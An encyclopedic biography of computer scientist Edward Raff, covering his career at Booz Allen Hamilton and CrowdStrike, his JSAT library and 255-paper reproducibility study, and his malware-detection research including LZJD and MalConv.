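# Edward Raff: Career and Research in Machine Learning

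## Education, posts and teaching

Edward Raff is an American computer scientist who works on machine learning, especially for detecting malicious software. He is a senior director at the security software company CrowdStrike and a visiting professor at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Before moving to CrowdStrike in 2025, he led machine-learning research at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, for part of that time as chief scientist. Researchers outside security may know him for JSAT, a Java machine-learning library he wrote, his attempt to reproduce 255 published papers, or his work on language models with the research group EleutherAI.

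Machine learning is a way of making programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. The fitted program is a model, and the examples are its training data. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several categories. Raff's classifiers usually sort program files into "benign" and "malicious". Malware is software written to harm or misuse a computer, such as ransomware, which locks the owner's files until the owner pays.

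Good training data for this is slow to produce. In *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) estimate that an experienced analyst needs hours to weeks to examine one program in detail, while a radiologist may label a scan in one to sixteen minutes. Skilled analysts may still disagree about the answer, partly because whoever wrote the file is trying to mislead them. Programs are also large. A single video game can exceed 40 gigabytes, while the 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, fit into 17 gigabytes when shrunk to a common size.

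Precision and recall measure how well a malware classifier works. Precision is the share of the files it flags that are malicious, and recall is the share of all malicious files that it flags. Suppose there are 1,000 files, 50 of them malicious, and the classifier flags 60 files, of which 40 are malicious. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or about 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Flagging every file would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 5%.

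### Degrees and early work

Raff received a bachelor's degree in computer science from Purdue University in 2012, a master's there in 2013 and a doctorate from UMBC in 2018. His UMBC faculty page, *Professor Edward Raff*, gives these dates and the title of his thesis, *Malware Detection and Cyber Security via Compression*. According to the notes to a podcast interview, KNN's *Can Machine Learning Keep Your Computer Safe?*, he did the doctorate while working full time and got his start in machine learning through "a happy accident while studying abroad". His Booz Allen profile also lists an MBA from Syracuse University's Whitman School of Management, without a year.

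The same profile credits him with earlier projects at the insurer State Farm and at Qualcomm, Microsoft and Texas Instruments, and with designing tools and tests there that are "still in use more than a decade later". The firm wrote this description and sells his services to clients. *Edward Raff*, his page in The Org's directory of company staff, lists the State Farm and Microsoft jobs as internships, which fits with his finishing his first degree in 2012.

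### Booz Allen Hamilton

The biographies from Booz Allen, UMBC and his publishers don't give the dates when he joined the firm or became chief scientist. The earliest definite date is February 8, 2019, when he gave a talk at College Park as a senior lead scientist at Booz Allen, according to the University of Maryland's announcement, *Machine Learning for Cyber Security* (2019). A UMBC talk notice, *Ed Raff on Machine Learning for Malware*, describes him as leading the firm's machine-learning research group. It is dated "Wed 2/17" and mentions his doctorate, so the year must be 2021.

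He was chief scientist by the time of the TWIML podcast episode *Attacking Malware with Adversarial Machine Learning with Edward Raff*, which was about one of his papers. His author page at the publisher Manning, *Edward Raff*, gives the same title. Manning probably wrote that biography for his 2022 textbook, which would put the promotion between early 2019 and about 2022. By June 2025 he was Director of Emerging AI, according to the author note in *How Large Language Models Work* (2025), which he wrote with Drew Farris and Stella Biderman. The Org also lists him, without dates, as a consultant, a lead associate and a distinguished scientist at the firm.

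In an interview covered by TWIML's article *Fighting Malware with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Raff described the firm's business as "renting out people's brains" to companies and government bodies. He said published papers show that such a firm's staff know the field, and that doing the research trains them to solve interesting problems. Manning lists his duties there as supervising internal research, recruiting and developing technical staff, working with university partners, winning business and helping several clients with advanced research.

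Much of the client work concerned adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to an input that make a model give a wrong answer. Raff advised clients to work out which models somebody would want to attack, such as a bank's fraud detector, and to defend those. He thought researchers exaggerated the danger by commonly testing attacks as if the attacker had the same training data and categories as the defender, when a malware author has no reason to have either. When Raff and his team varied the overlap between the two sides' data, less overlap generally meant fewer successful attacks, although TWIML notes that the decline was uneven and may not generalize.

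A bank or regulator faces a different attacker, one who supplies the data and knows the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) studied troubled companies that want to make their annual reports look better. Investors look at earnings per share, while accountants screen for fraud with published formulas such as the M-score, a weighted sum of eight ratios in which a result above −1.78 suggests manipulation. Both figures come from the report the company writes. The company has to raise its earnings and lower its fraud score, but these goals conflict, so an attack that targets their average tends to achieve one at the expense of the other. Raff and his Syracuse University co-authors developed a method that shifts effort toward whichever goal remains unmet. It found about twenty times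 as many successful manipulations as standard attacks. In roughly half of the cases, a company could inflate its earnings by 100–200% while cutting its fraud score by 15%; in the rest, it could do only one of the two. Two certified accountants and a lawyer helped keep the permitted manipulations realistic.

The clearest case of his research going into daily use is a malware classifier that had run for several years inside the US federal government, according to Raff, Curtin and colleagues (2025) in *Zipf-Gramming*. The team collects the short runs of bytes that occur most often across a large set of harmless and malicious programs, and fits a linear model that adds up a weight for each run a file contains. Such a classifier takes up less than two megabytes and classifies a file in under ten milliseconds. It doesn't parse the file's structure, so a malformed file can't make it crash. It screens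 every file first and picks out the smaller number that deserve a slower program or a human analyst.

### The move to CrowdStrike

Raff moved from Booz Allen to CrowdStrike in the middle of this work, most likely in the summer or early autumn of 2025. On March 26, 2025 he was still promoting a malware-labeling tool under a Booz Allen tag on the social network Bluesky. His profile there, edwardraffml.bsky.social (2025), later read "Sr. Director @CrowdStrike. Visiting Prof @UMBC". The July 2025 paper on financial reports gives his Booz Allen address, though authors often leave an old address on a paper for some months after they move. *Zipf-Gramming*, which appeared at a conference in Seoul that November, lists him at CrowdStrike and most of his co-authors still at Booz Allen. The Org also dates the new post to 2025.

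Raff's recent papers place him at CrowdStrike. In *Trouble With Time* (2026), for example, he and Kapoor both give CrowdStrike addresses. Two pages that readers are likely to find first are out of date and still place him at Booz Allen. The UMBC faculty page describes him as leading the company's research group, in the same words as the 2021 talk notice. The Manning page lists him as chief scientist there, directly above a book from October 2026, so the publisher evidently updated the list of titles but not the biography.

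Some of Raff's work at CrowdStrike concerns intruders who use no malware. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, deals with people who misuse the security product itself. An intruder might trick an employee into giving up a login, enter the customer's CrowdStrike account and switch off the detections that would have exposed the rest of the break-in. The company's older defense was a set of fixed rules, such as an alert whenever somebody logged in from a non-standard browser. The rules produced many false alarms and caught little.

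The new system first collects CrowdStrike's data on each risky action: the browser and device, the network address, the kind of customer, and any open security tickets. A user who has only used Chrome will look unfamiliar on the first day with Firefox. An anomaly detector then repeatedly splits the data at random. Events isolated after only a few splits are unusual, and the system drops the rest. Unusual events are often harmless (a legitimate company can have a rare VPN), so a second stage scores them using human judgment. Investigators ranked the warning signs from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad", and a formula bases most of the score on the worst sign present. Investigators then receive the events that score above a threshold, with an explanation of what raised the score.

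Recall limits how many events the first stage can discard. On past data, the detector retained every known case of abuse when it passed on the most unusual 20% of events, and 40% of the cases when it passed on 2.5% or less. If ten events in 100,000 were hostile, keeping all ten would mean passing on 20,000, too many for any team of investigators to read, so the system has a second stage. Drew and colleagues report that the system raised coverage of product abuse by 35% and cut monthly alerts by 30%. Both are useful gains, but the coverage figure is based on incidents the company already knew about from old alerts, threat-hunting tickets, manual investigations and attacks staged by its own staff, and the recall figures don't count abuse that nobody noticed.

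*Trouble With Time* is about how to test a malware classifier fairly. The tester should train it on older files and try it on newer ones, since a classifier that has already seen later files will look better than it is. This requires a date for every file. Windows programs carry a timestamp of when they were compiled, but it can be false, and malware authors have a reputation for changing it. Researchers therefore prefer the date when a file was first submitted to VirusTotal, an online scanning service, but not all of them have access to that date.

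Raff and Kapoor tried to estimate the missing date from the file, using EMBER2024, a data set with about 2.9 million Windows programs of the relevant kind, half of them malicious. They tried several types of model, and none worked. The errors were as large as a substantial part of the period the data set covers, and no method could put the files in a useful order by date. The models could, however, spot timestamps that were plainly wrong. Harmless programs had unreliable timestamps about as often as malicious ones, so an odd timestamp is rather weak evidence that anyone is hiding something. One innocent explanation is that some build tools replace the timestamp with a fixed marker so that the same source code always produces an identical file.

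### UMBC, books and conferences

Raff was a visiting professor at UMBC by the time of the February 2019 talk, and he still gave the university as his second affiliation in June 2026. *The Science of Data*, an archived, undated page from UMBC's graduate data science programs, instead lists him as "Adjunct Instructor", which may be an earlier post or the programs' own name for the same teaching. The faculty page lists one course under his name, Practical Deep Learning, with four entries. According to KNN, he also works closely with two UMBC research groups, the DREAM and IRAL labs.

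Manning published Raff's 600-page textbook *Inside Deep Learning* in April 2022. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, models made of many layers of simple calculations. The book introduces each type of network with plain explanations and annotated code in PyTorch, a programming library for building them, and aims to be readable for people new to machine learning. A much shorter ebook, *Inside the LLM*, followed in October 2026. Its four chapters explain how language models work.

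Raff has also twice chaired both a workshop on AI for cyber security and the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS), according to his Simon & Schuster author page, which gets the conference's name wrong and gives no years. He was an editor of the CAMLIS proceedings published in 2023, which cover the 2022 meeting, and of the volumes published in 2024 and 2025. These don't establish when he was chair, since an editor need not have held that role. Booz Allen lists him as a senior member of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). On September 1, 2025, he posted on Bluesky that something had come in the mail to make the IEEE membership "super official".

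## JSAT and the attempt to reproduce 255 papers

Raff's research on reproducibility began with JSAT, the Java Statistical Analysis Tool, a free library of machine-learning algorithms. He built it mostly by programming methods described in published papers, and he kept notes on both the methods that worked and those that never did.

### The library

JSAT covers classification, regression (predicting a number, such as a price) and clustering (grouping similar items that nobody has labeled). It has more than 70 algorithms for classification and regression and 18 for clustering, in about 202,000 lines of code (Raff, 2017). The library is pure Java with no outside dependencies, so developers can add it to any Java project without conflicts with other software. Its GNU GPL license lets anyone use and change the code, but people who distribute a modified version must share its source code. Raff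 wrote almost every algorithm from the original paper instead of translating someone else's program.

Raff argued that Java lacked a general-purpose library that was both fast and flexible. He named Weka and Java-ML as existing options, but he timed JSAT only against Weka and two libraries in C and C++, LIBLINEAR and BudgetedSVM. He ran the tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. JSAT trained faster than Weka on all six algorithms he compared. The gap was small for a random forest (125 seconds against 143) and large for a support vector machine (973 against 7,904). JSAT was faster than LIBLINEAR in one comparison and slower in the other.

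JSAT's largest reported speedup over Weka was on k-means, a common clustering method, which it ran 170 times faster. Part of that speedup comes from using a faster version of k-means. When both used the same version, JSAT took 36 seconds and Weka took 1,011, so JSAT was about 28 times faster. Error rates were mostly close, though each comes from a single run, and JSAT's random forest had a somewhat higher error rate than Weka's (4.19% against 3.26%).

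JSAT seems to have become inactive since. According to Ecosyste.ms' *EdwardRaff / JSAT*, a catalog entry from about mid-2024, nobody had pushed new code for over a year and 14 reported issues were open. The entry lists only one dependency, JUnit, a tool for running tests.

### How the study worked

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff writes that most of the reproduction attempts were meant to add something to the JSAT library. Before JSAT, he had spent four years on a library for high-precision arithmetic, where fixing a bug often meant hunting for a paper he had lost and working it out again. With JSAT, he took notes from the start. He had avoided most advanced mathematics at university, and programming an algorithm was his quickest way to understand it.

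The study is about independent reproducibility, which means obtaining a paper's results without using its authors' code. Raff argues that a scientifically complete paper should be reproducible in this way. If the results can be obtained only with the authors' program, the paper may omit a step or describe the program incorrectly.

Raff included 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017. Each had to propose at least one new method, and he had to have first tried to reproduce it between the start of 2012 and the end of 2017. He left out 2018 because some papers take years to reproduce, so recent ones would have looked less reproducible than they were. He also left out papers by close friends, coworkers and academic advisors, and any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded in reproducing it. He allowed the use of standard libraries.

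Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large speedups, he accepted any result of the same order of magnitude, such as 300 times faster when the published figure was 700. Where a paper ranked its method against others, about 90% of the rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, or judged by eye when the results were outputs such as generated images.

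Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. Gundersen and Kjensmo had earlier estimated a rate of 26%, but they scored papers on their documentation and didn't try to run anything.

### What went with success

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested each one for a link with successful reproduction. Ten were significant at the usual threshold, a p-value of 0.05 or less, which means a link at least that strong would appear at most 5% of the time if there were none. The table gives his counts for those ten features and for two that were not significant.

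| Feature | p-value | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 9.68 × 10⁻²⁵ | 45 of 45 "excellent", 14 of 75 "low" |
| Theory or experiment | 1.55 × 10⁻⁹ | 66 of 80 empirical, 31 of 84 theoretical |
| Authors' replies | 6.01 × 10⁻⁸ | 22 of 26 with a reply, 1 of 24 without |
| Settings specified | 8.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 138 of 192 specified, 21 of 55 not |
| Algorithm difficulty | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 82 of 103 low, 30 of 64 high |
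| Computing power needed | 8.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 24 of 29 needing a graphics chip, 0 of 10 needing a cluster |
| Pseudocode | 2.31 × 10⁻⁴ | 58 of 79 with none, 23 of 57 with terse steps |
| Main topic | 7.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 27 of 28 on deep learning, 0 of 6 Bayesian |
| Equations per page | 0.004 | Fewer equations, more success |
| Tables per page | 0.010 | More tables, more success |
| Released code | 0.213 | 92 of 136 with code, 70 of 119 without |
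| Year of publication | 0.964 | No trend |

As expected, papers that specified their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, were reproduced more often, and papers with hard algorithms less often. More surprisingly, papers with very detailed pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm partway between prose and a program, did well, and so did papers with none. Papers did worse when their pseudocode was a short list of steps that repeatedly referred the reader to other parts of the text. Raff's explanation is that a paper without pseudocode can still explain its method well in prose, while a terse list often explains it badly.

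Raff tested two explanations for why papers with more equations were harder to reproduce. They might describe harder algorithms, or they might be harder to read. The data supported the second explanation. The most readable papers averaged 2.25 equations per page and the less readable groups averaged between 3.6 and 3.9, while the difficulty of the algorithm had no significant link to the number of equations. The least readable papers were also three to six pages shorter on average, so he suggested that conferences raise their page limits.

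The year of publication made no difference to whether Raff could reproduce a paper, which led him to remark that either there is no reproducibility crisis or there has been one for decades. Most of the papers date from 2000 or later, though, so the study provides little evidence about the 1980s and 1990s.

### How much the numbers can bear

Testing 26 features at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about one false positive on average even if none of them mattered. A simple and rather strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0019. The equation count (p = 0.004) and the table count (p = 0.010) no longer pass, but the other eight still do, most of them easily.

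Readability has by far the smallest p-value, but no statistical correction can fix the way it was measured. Raff rated each paper by how many times he had to read it before he thought he had the whole algorithm in code. One reading made a paper "excellent" and six or more made it "low". This is close to measuring how hard the paper was to implement, since he was likely to reread a paper when his implementation didn't work. It isn't very surprising, then, that readability and successful reproduction go together, and the result doesn't show how much an author would gain by writing better prose.

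The link between authors' replies and successful reproduction is also not clearly causal. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers and reproduced 23 of them, or 46%, well below his overall rate, presumably because he wrote when he was stuck. Helpful answers may well have made some of those reproductions possible. But Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, point out that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to answer. Pineau and colleagues add that large replication studies in other fields saw no similar gain from involving the original authors.

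Many of the features also overlap. Deep-learning papers tend to be experimental and to need graphics chips, so three rows of the table may partly cover the same papers.

Raff reproduced 68% of the papers with released code and 59% of those without. A simple 95% confidence interval for that nine-point gap runs from about −3 to +21 points, so the result doesn't rule out a useful benefit. (The paper's appendix gives the p-value as 0.184, which matches the counts better than the 0.213 in its main table.) The gap could also be overstated, because Raff excluded a paper if he got stuck and looked at its code. This could only happen to papers that had code, so some failures may be missing from that group. Since he never used the released code in his reproductions, the study can't show whether using it helps. He was testing whether papers that come with code are better written, and the result was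 inconclusive.

Raff chose and attempted every paper himself, and he warns that someone with a different background might find different papers hard. He was no expert in Bayesian methods, which may be why he failed to reproduce any of the six Bayesian papers he tried. Other papers may have been easier to reproduce because many in JSAT described popular algorithms that others had already reproduced and explained in lecture notes. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think his 63.5% success rate is probably too high for machine learning as a whole, partly because implementing many related methods makes the next one easier. Raff's data is some evidence against that last point, because the year he first tried a paper had no significant link with success (p = 0.674).

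A failure in this study means only that Raff didn't manage to reproduce the paper. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. From memory, he blamed his failures on unclear notation, missing steps and settings, and formulas given without their derivatives.

### Time and citations

One of Raff's successful attempts took four and a half years, on and off, and would have counted as a failure if he had stopped after four. This led him to ask how long reproduction takes, using survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. In his analysis, a successful reproduction corresponds to a patient's death, and a paper that nobody ever reproduces is treated as surviving indefinitely.

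For *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), Raff took start dates from his reference manager and end dates from JSAT's GitHub history. That gave times for 90 of the 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days, but a few papers took years, which raised the mean to 218.8 days. He had no times for the failures, so he assumed he had spent at least the mean on each. Using the median instead gave similar results.

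He fitted a Cox model, in which each feature multiplies the rate at which papers get reproduced:

λ(t | x) = exp(xᵀβ) · λ₀(t)

Here λ₀(t) is the baseline rate at time t, x is the list of a paper's features and β is the list of their weights. "Excellent" readability multiplied the rate by 4.46 and "low" readability by 0.27. These are changes in the chance that a paper not yet reproduced will be reproduced at a given moment, although Raff describes them as changes in the time needed. The circular definition of readability also affects this analysis.

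A more flexible version of the model, built from decision trees, suggested that papers had been taking longer to reproduce since 2005. This is only thin support for the idea of a growing crisis, which the 2019 study had not found. The simpler model showed no effect of publication year, and the times were counted in calendar days, which include time spent on jobs, holidays and other projects. Raff calls the results initial evidence. He estimated that better evidence would require 125 people to keep records for eight years each, a thousand years of effort in total.

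He then examined whether reproducible papers are cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had concluded that papers that fail to replicate get more citations. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022), Raff reanalyzed their data with a model that follows citations year by year and allows for differences between fields. He found no relationship between reproducibility and citations in economics, psychology or social science. In medicine and in his own machine-learning data, reproducible papers were cited more, and so were machine-learning papers with released code.

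The machine-learning result calls for caution because of how Raff picked the papers. Famous algorithms collect many citations, and they also come with lecture notes that made them easier for him to implement, so fame could account for some of the link between citations and reproducibility. Other researchers can't easily check this because Raff has never published the titles. He feared that readers would take nearly 100 papers marked "not reproducible by this author" as simply not reproducible, and that junior researchers would suffer for it. He had already received some heated emails. In the version he released, he added a little noise to the citation counts to make the papers harder to identify.

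### Is releasing code enough?

Part of this argument is about what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers and sorted them into eight topics, including how to choose between models and how to keep data labels accurate. They use "reproducibility" for cases where a different team gets the same results with the original code and data, and "replicability" for cases where it uses its own code, its own data or both. They classify the 255-paper study as replicability. Two years earlier, Raff had used the two terms in almost the opposite way.

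In their opinion piece *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) accept that releasing code is good and speeds up the adoption of a method, but they object to treating it as the solution to reproducibility and to conferences requiring it. They argue that without code, people can use a method only if they manage to rebuild it from the paper, so a method that spreads has been shown to be reproducible. If code is available, authors can leave details out of the paper, and reviewers may run the code and see that it works without checking that it does what the paper describes.

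Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential method for turning words into lists of numbers. The released code and the paper don't perform the same steps, and nobody documented this publicly for six years. They suggest that the field might have been better off if the code had stayed private, because failed attempts to reproduce the method would have pushed its authors to correct the paper. They may be right, but people can only discover a mismatch between paper and code if they can read the code, and without it many might have given up on a very useful method. Raff and Farris admit that they don't know how to design a good experiment to test this. The 2024 review lists their piece among those that argue for a strategy without evidence that it works.

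Pineau and colleagues, who organized a reproducibility program at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, argued for releasing code. In 2019 the program introduced a checklist for authors, a challenge to reproduce accepted papers and a policy that expected authors to release code with them. Critics objected that sharing code also spreads its mistakes. The organizers agreed that rebuilding a method from its description has value, but answered that checking a result is much easier with the original code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. Reviewers reported looking at the code in 2,255 cases and finding it useful in 1,315. The organizers acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that the papers got better. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the policy didn't make code compulsory.

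Newer evidence favors releasing code if the aim is simply to reproduce a result. In a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Gundersen and colleagues spent up to 40 hours on each of 22 highly cited papers, using the original code where it existed. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data, compared with five of the 15 with data only. Even messy or incomplete code helped. The sample is tiny (Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.06), but the gap is large. The finding doesn't contradict Raff's result, because he didn't use the original authors' code. Gundersen and colleagues also share his worry that running the original code can repeat its errors.

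*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which cites Raff's 162 out of 255, tested whether AI agents could reproduce published results. It gave four AI models 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and one result to reproduce from each. The best success rate was 41% for papers whose authors had released code, data and the trained model, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where there was no code. The last group is the closest to Raff's test, but its 15% isn't comparable to Raff's 63.5%, because the agents had to match a specific number in a single attempt, while Raff could return to a paper for years.

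The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so these rates also don't show the best that AI can do. Each group contains different papers, and the ones without code may have been harder anyway. The agents' most common mistake was to write a method from scratch and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. Authors caused some of the trouble too, because the files released for seven papers gave a setting that differed from the one in the paper, a small version of the word2vec problem.

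## Malware experiments with Charles Nicholas

Charles Nicholas, a professor of computer science at UMBC, supervised Raff's doctorate and remained a co-author afterwards. He earned his own doctorate at Ohio State University in 1988 and joined UMBC the same year, according to *Classifying Malware using Data Compression* (2018), UMBC's notice for a talk he gave on his work with Raff. His earlier research was on storing and searching large document collections. Analysts face a similar problem with program files, because they want to find the known files that resemble an unknown one.

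In his thesis, *Malware Detection and Cyber Security via Compression*, Raff (2018) set out to build one method that works on any kind of file. Most security tools handle a single platform, such as Windows or Android, and take years to adapt to another. Malware authors also break the rules of file formats, sometimes to slow analysts down or hide who wrote the file, and sometimes because the violation is part of the attack. A tool that depends on those rules may then fail. Compression programs don't need those rules, because they shorten a file by finding repeated strings of bytes, whatever the bytes mean.

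### LZJD

Researchers were already using compression to compare files. If two files are alike, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. The Normalized Compression Distance puts this into a formula, where C(x) is the size of file x after compression and xy is the two files joined end to end:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

This worked on malware, but compression is slow, which limited the method to collections of about 10,000 files.

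Raff and Nicholas's Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance (LZJD), from 2017, borrows only the step in which a compression program collects strings. The program reads a file from the start, takes the shortest string it hasn't collected yet, adds it to a set and carries on from the next byte. It then compares the sets A and B of two files by the share of strings they have in common:

LZJD(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

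For the file ABABAB, the program collects A and then B. The next A is already in the set, so the program extends it to AB, which is new. The last two letters, AB, are already in the set, so the final set is {A, B, AB}. The file ABBABB gives {A, B, BA, BB}. Together the two sets contain five different strings and share two, A and B, so the distance is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

A large file produces too many strings to compare quickly, so the program turns each string into a number with a hash function and keeps only the 1,024 smallest numbers. Because the hash function scatters the numbers evenly, these work like a random sample of all the strings. The typical error is about 1/√1024, or 3%, however large the file is, and the resulting fingerprint takes up about 4 kilobytes.

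In *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash*, Raff and Nicholas (2017) compared LZJD with ssdeep and sdhash, the two best-known tools for finding similar files. The malware tests measured how well each tool assigned a file to its family, a group of related malware, by finding the most similar file whose family was known. The fragment test measured how well each tool matched a small piece of a file to its source among 4,475 ordinary files.

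| Test | ssdeep | sdhash | LZJD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware, 9 families | 38.4% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| Android malware, 20 families | 13.6% | 5.8% | 81.3% |
| Fragments of 1% of a file | 0% | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Time to compare all pairs of files | 32.1 s | 496.5 s | 8.2 s |

On the Android files, sdhash did barely better than guessing because it reacted to features that nearly all the apps share. LZJD, however, took 12–60% longer than sdhash to make fingerprints in the malware tests, and its fingerprints are far larger than ssdeep's, which are about 57 bytes. Random-looking data also distorts LZJD's scores, since almost every string in such data is new. The scores are better for ranking files than for deciding whether two files match. A fragment containing 1% of a file scored only about 1.3 out of 100 against that file, but that was usually still the highest score.

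### MalConv

In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network called MalConv to detect malware from a program's raw bytes. (An EXE is a Windows program file.) Unlike LZJD, MalConv learns which strings are signs of malware. It could take in about two million bytes, over a hundred times the length of the longest sequences that earlier networks had classified. Nicholas was a co-author, as were two researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, and the paper appeared at an AAAI workshop in 2018.

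MalConv first replaces each byte with an embedding, here a list of eight numbers that it learns in training. The byte's own value, from 0 to 255, would be misleading, because byte 65 isn't necessarily more like byte 66 than like byte 200. Next comes the convolution, in which 128 filters, each a detector for some pattern, examine the file in windows of 500 bytes. Every filter has a partner that acts as a gate. If a is the filter's response to a window and b is the partner's, the network passes on

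h = a × σ(b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gate near 0 blocks the response and a gate near 1 lets it through. The pooling step then keeps each filter's largest response anywhere in the file, and the final layers turn those 128 numbers into a decision, benign or malicious.

Taking the maximum suits programs because the parts of a Windows file can come in almost any order, so it shouldn't matter where a filter finds its pattern. Malicious code may also be a tiny part of an otherwise normal program, and an average over the whole file would hide it.

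An antivirus company supplied 400,000 training files, half of them malicious, and later a set of about two million. The team tested the network on 77,349 other files from the company and on 65,821 from public sources. The public files are the harder test because they don't share any quirks of the company's collection. The public files were unsuitable for training because the harmless ones came from a clean copy of Windows with some common applications, and models learned to recognize Microsoft's software rather than harmless software in general.

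The table gives accuracy with harmless and malicious files counted equally. The n-gram model weighs short runs of bytes, as does the classifier that Raff's team runs in the federal government. The header network reads only part of the file header, which describes how the file is laid out.

| Model | Training files | Public test | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 400,000 | 88.1% | 89.6% |
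| Byte n-grams | 400,000 | 87.0% | 92.5% |
| Header network | 400,000 | 90.8% | 83.7% |
| MalConv | 2 million | 94.0% | 90.9% |
| Byte n-grams | 2 million | 82.6% | 91.6% |

With the smaller training set, MalConv didn't have the highest accuracy on either test, but it did about equally well on both. With more data it improved, while the n-gram model got worse on the public files. One likely reason is that n-gram models had taken almost all their information from the header. When the team checked 224 files, about 60% of the regions MalConv relied on were in the header, and the rest included parts of the program's code.

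Batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training, stopped MalConv from learning. Test accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. The team's explanation is that the same byte can be text, code or part of an icon, so the network's internal numbers don't form the single bell curve that the technique assumes.

### The memory problem

Training MalConv on the two million files took a month and used 128 gigabytes of memory across eight graphics chips. Most of that memory held the early layers' output for every part of every file, which training normally has to store. Despite the paper's title, the network read only the first two megabytes of a program, so an attacker could hide malicious code from it by placing the code after that point.

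*Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020), a paper for the 2021 AAAI conference, removed the limit on file length. The researchers noticed that pooling keeps only 128 responses, so only the windows that produced them affect training. Their program first scans the file in pieces, storing only each filter's best response so far and its position. It then joins these windows into a sequence of at most 128 × 512 = 65,536 bytes and runs the network on that sequence, this time storing the values needed for training. In principle, joining two windows could create a pattern that wasn't in the file, but the researchers never saw this happen.

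Memory use fell to 1.1 gigabytes regardless of file length, and one pass through the training data took 70 minutes instead of 21 and a half hours. The network processed even the longest file, at 271 megabytes, in full. Reading whole files didn't make it more accurate (91.1% against 91.3%), so the benefits were lower memory use, faster training and coverage of what came after the first two megabytes of a file.

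The team used some of the saved memory for a second sub-network that summarizes the whole file and weakens responses that matter less in that context. Encryption code, for example, is more suspicious in a program that also opens the user's files. The original MalConv couldn't connect clues like these when they were in different parts of a file. With this addition, accuracy rose to 93.3%.

### Where the two methods stand now

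Those accuracy figures come from EMBER2018, a public benchmark with 600,000 training programs and 200,000 newer ones for testing. Raff and colleagues also tested LZJD on it, and LZJD's accuracy was only 73.4%. They also give each method's AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one. LZJD's was 85.0%, the original MalConv's 97.2% and its successor's 98.0%. A model using features chosen by experts, such as entries in the header, had an AUC of 99.6%, so MalConv's successor put about five times as many pairs in the wrong order as that model did.

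*Evaluating Ensemble and Deep Learning Models for Static Malware Detection* (2025) likewise reports that LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, consistently beats MalConv when it has such features. Reading raw bytes may still help. Researchers at the antivirus company Avast found that a similar network performed nearly as well as their expert features, and that combining the two raised accuracy by 4%.

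*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes no results for MalConv, its successor or LZJD, so the newer benchmark doesn't show how they would perform on recent malware. Raff co-wrote the paper without Nicholas, although the two had released two other malware data sets with Robert Joyce in 2023. The 14 models published with the benchmark all use LightGBM. For legal reasons, the team distributes features and labels but not the programs, so anyone testing a method that reads raw bytes has to download the files from VirusTotal.

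EMBER2024 covers about 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs. The training files come from 52 weeks and the test files from the following 12. LightGBM caught 94.5% of the malware in the test while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless files. EMBER2024 also includes 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. In a test using these files, a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that drop occurred because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of this one, and rarer malware lowers precision for the same model. But AUC, which doesn't depend on that balance, also fell, from 0.997 to 0.954. The combined score fell less, to 0.899, on malware from families that were missing from the training data.

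MalConv and LZJD are now mainly of historical interest. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) credits MalConv with pioneering malware detection from raw bytes and then moves on to Transformers, the type of network used in current language models. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) names LightGBM with expert features as the reference detector.

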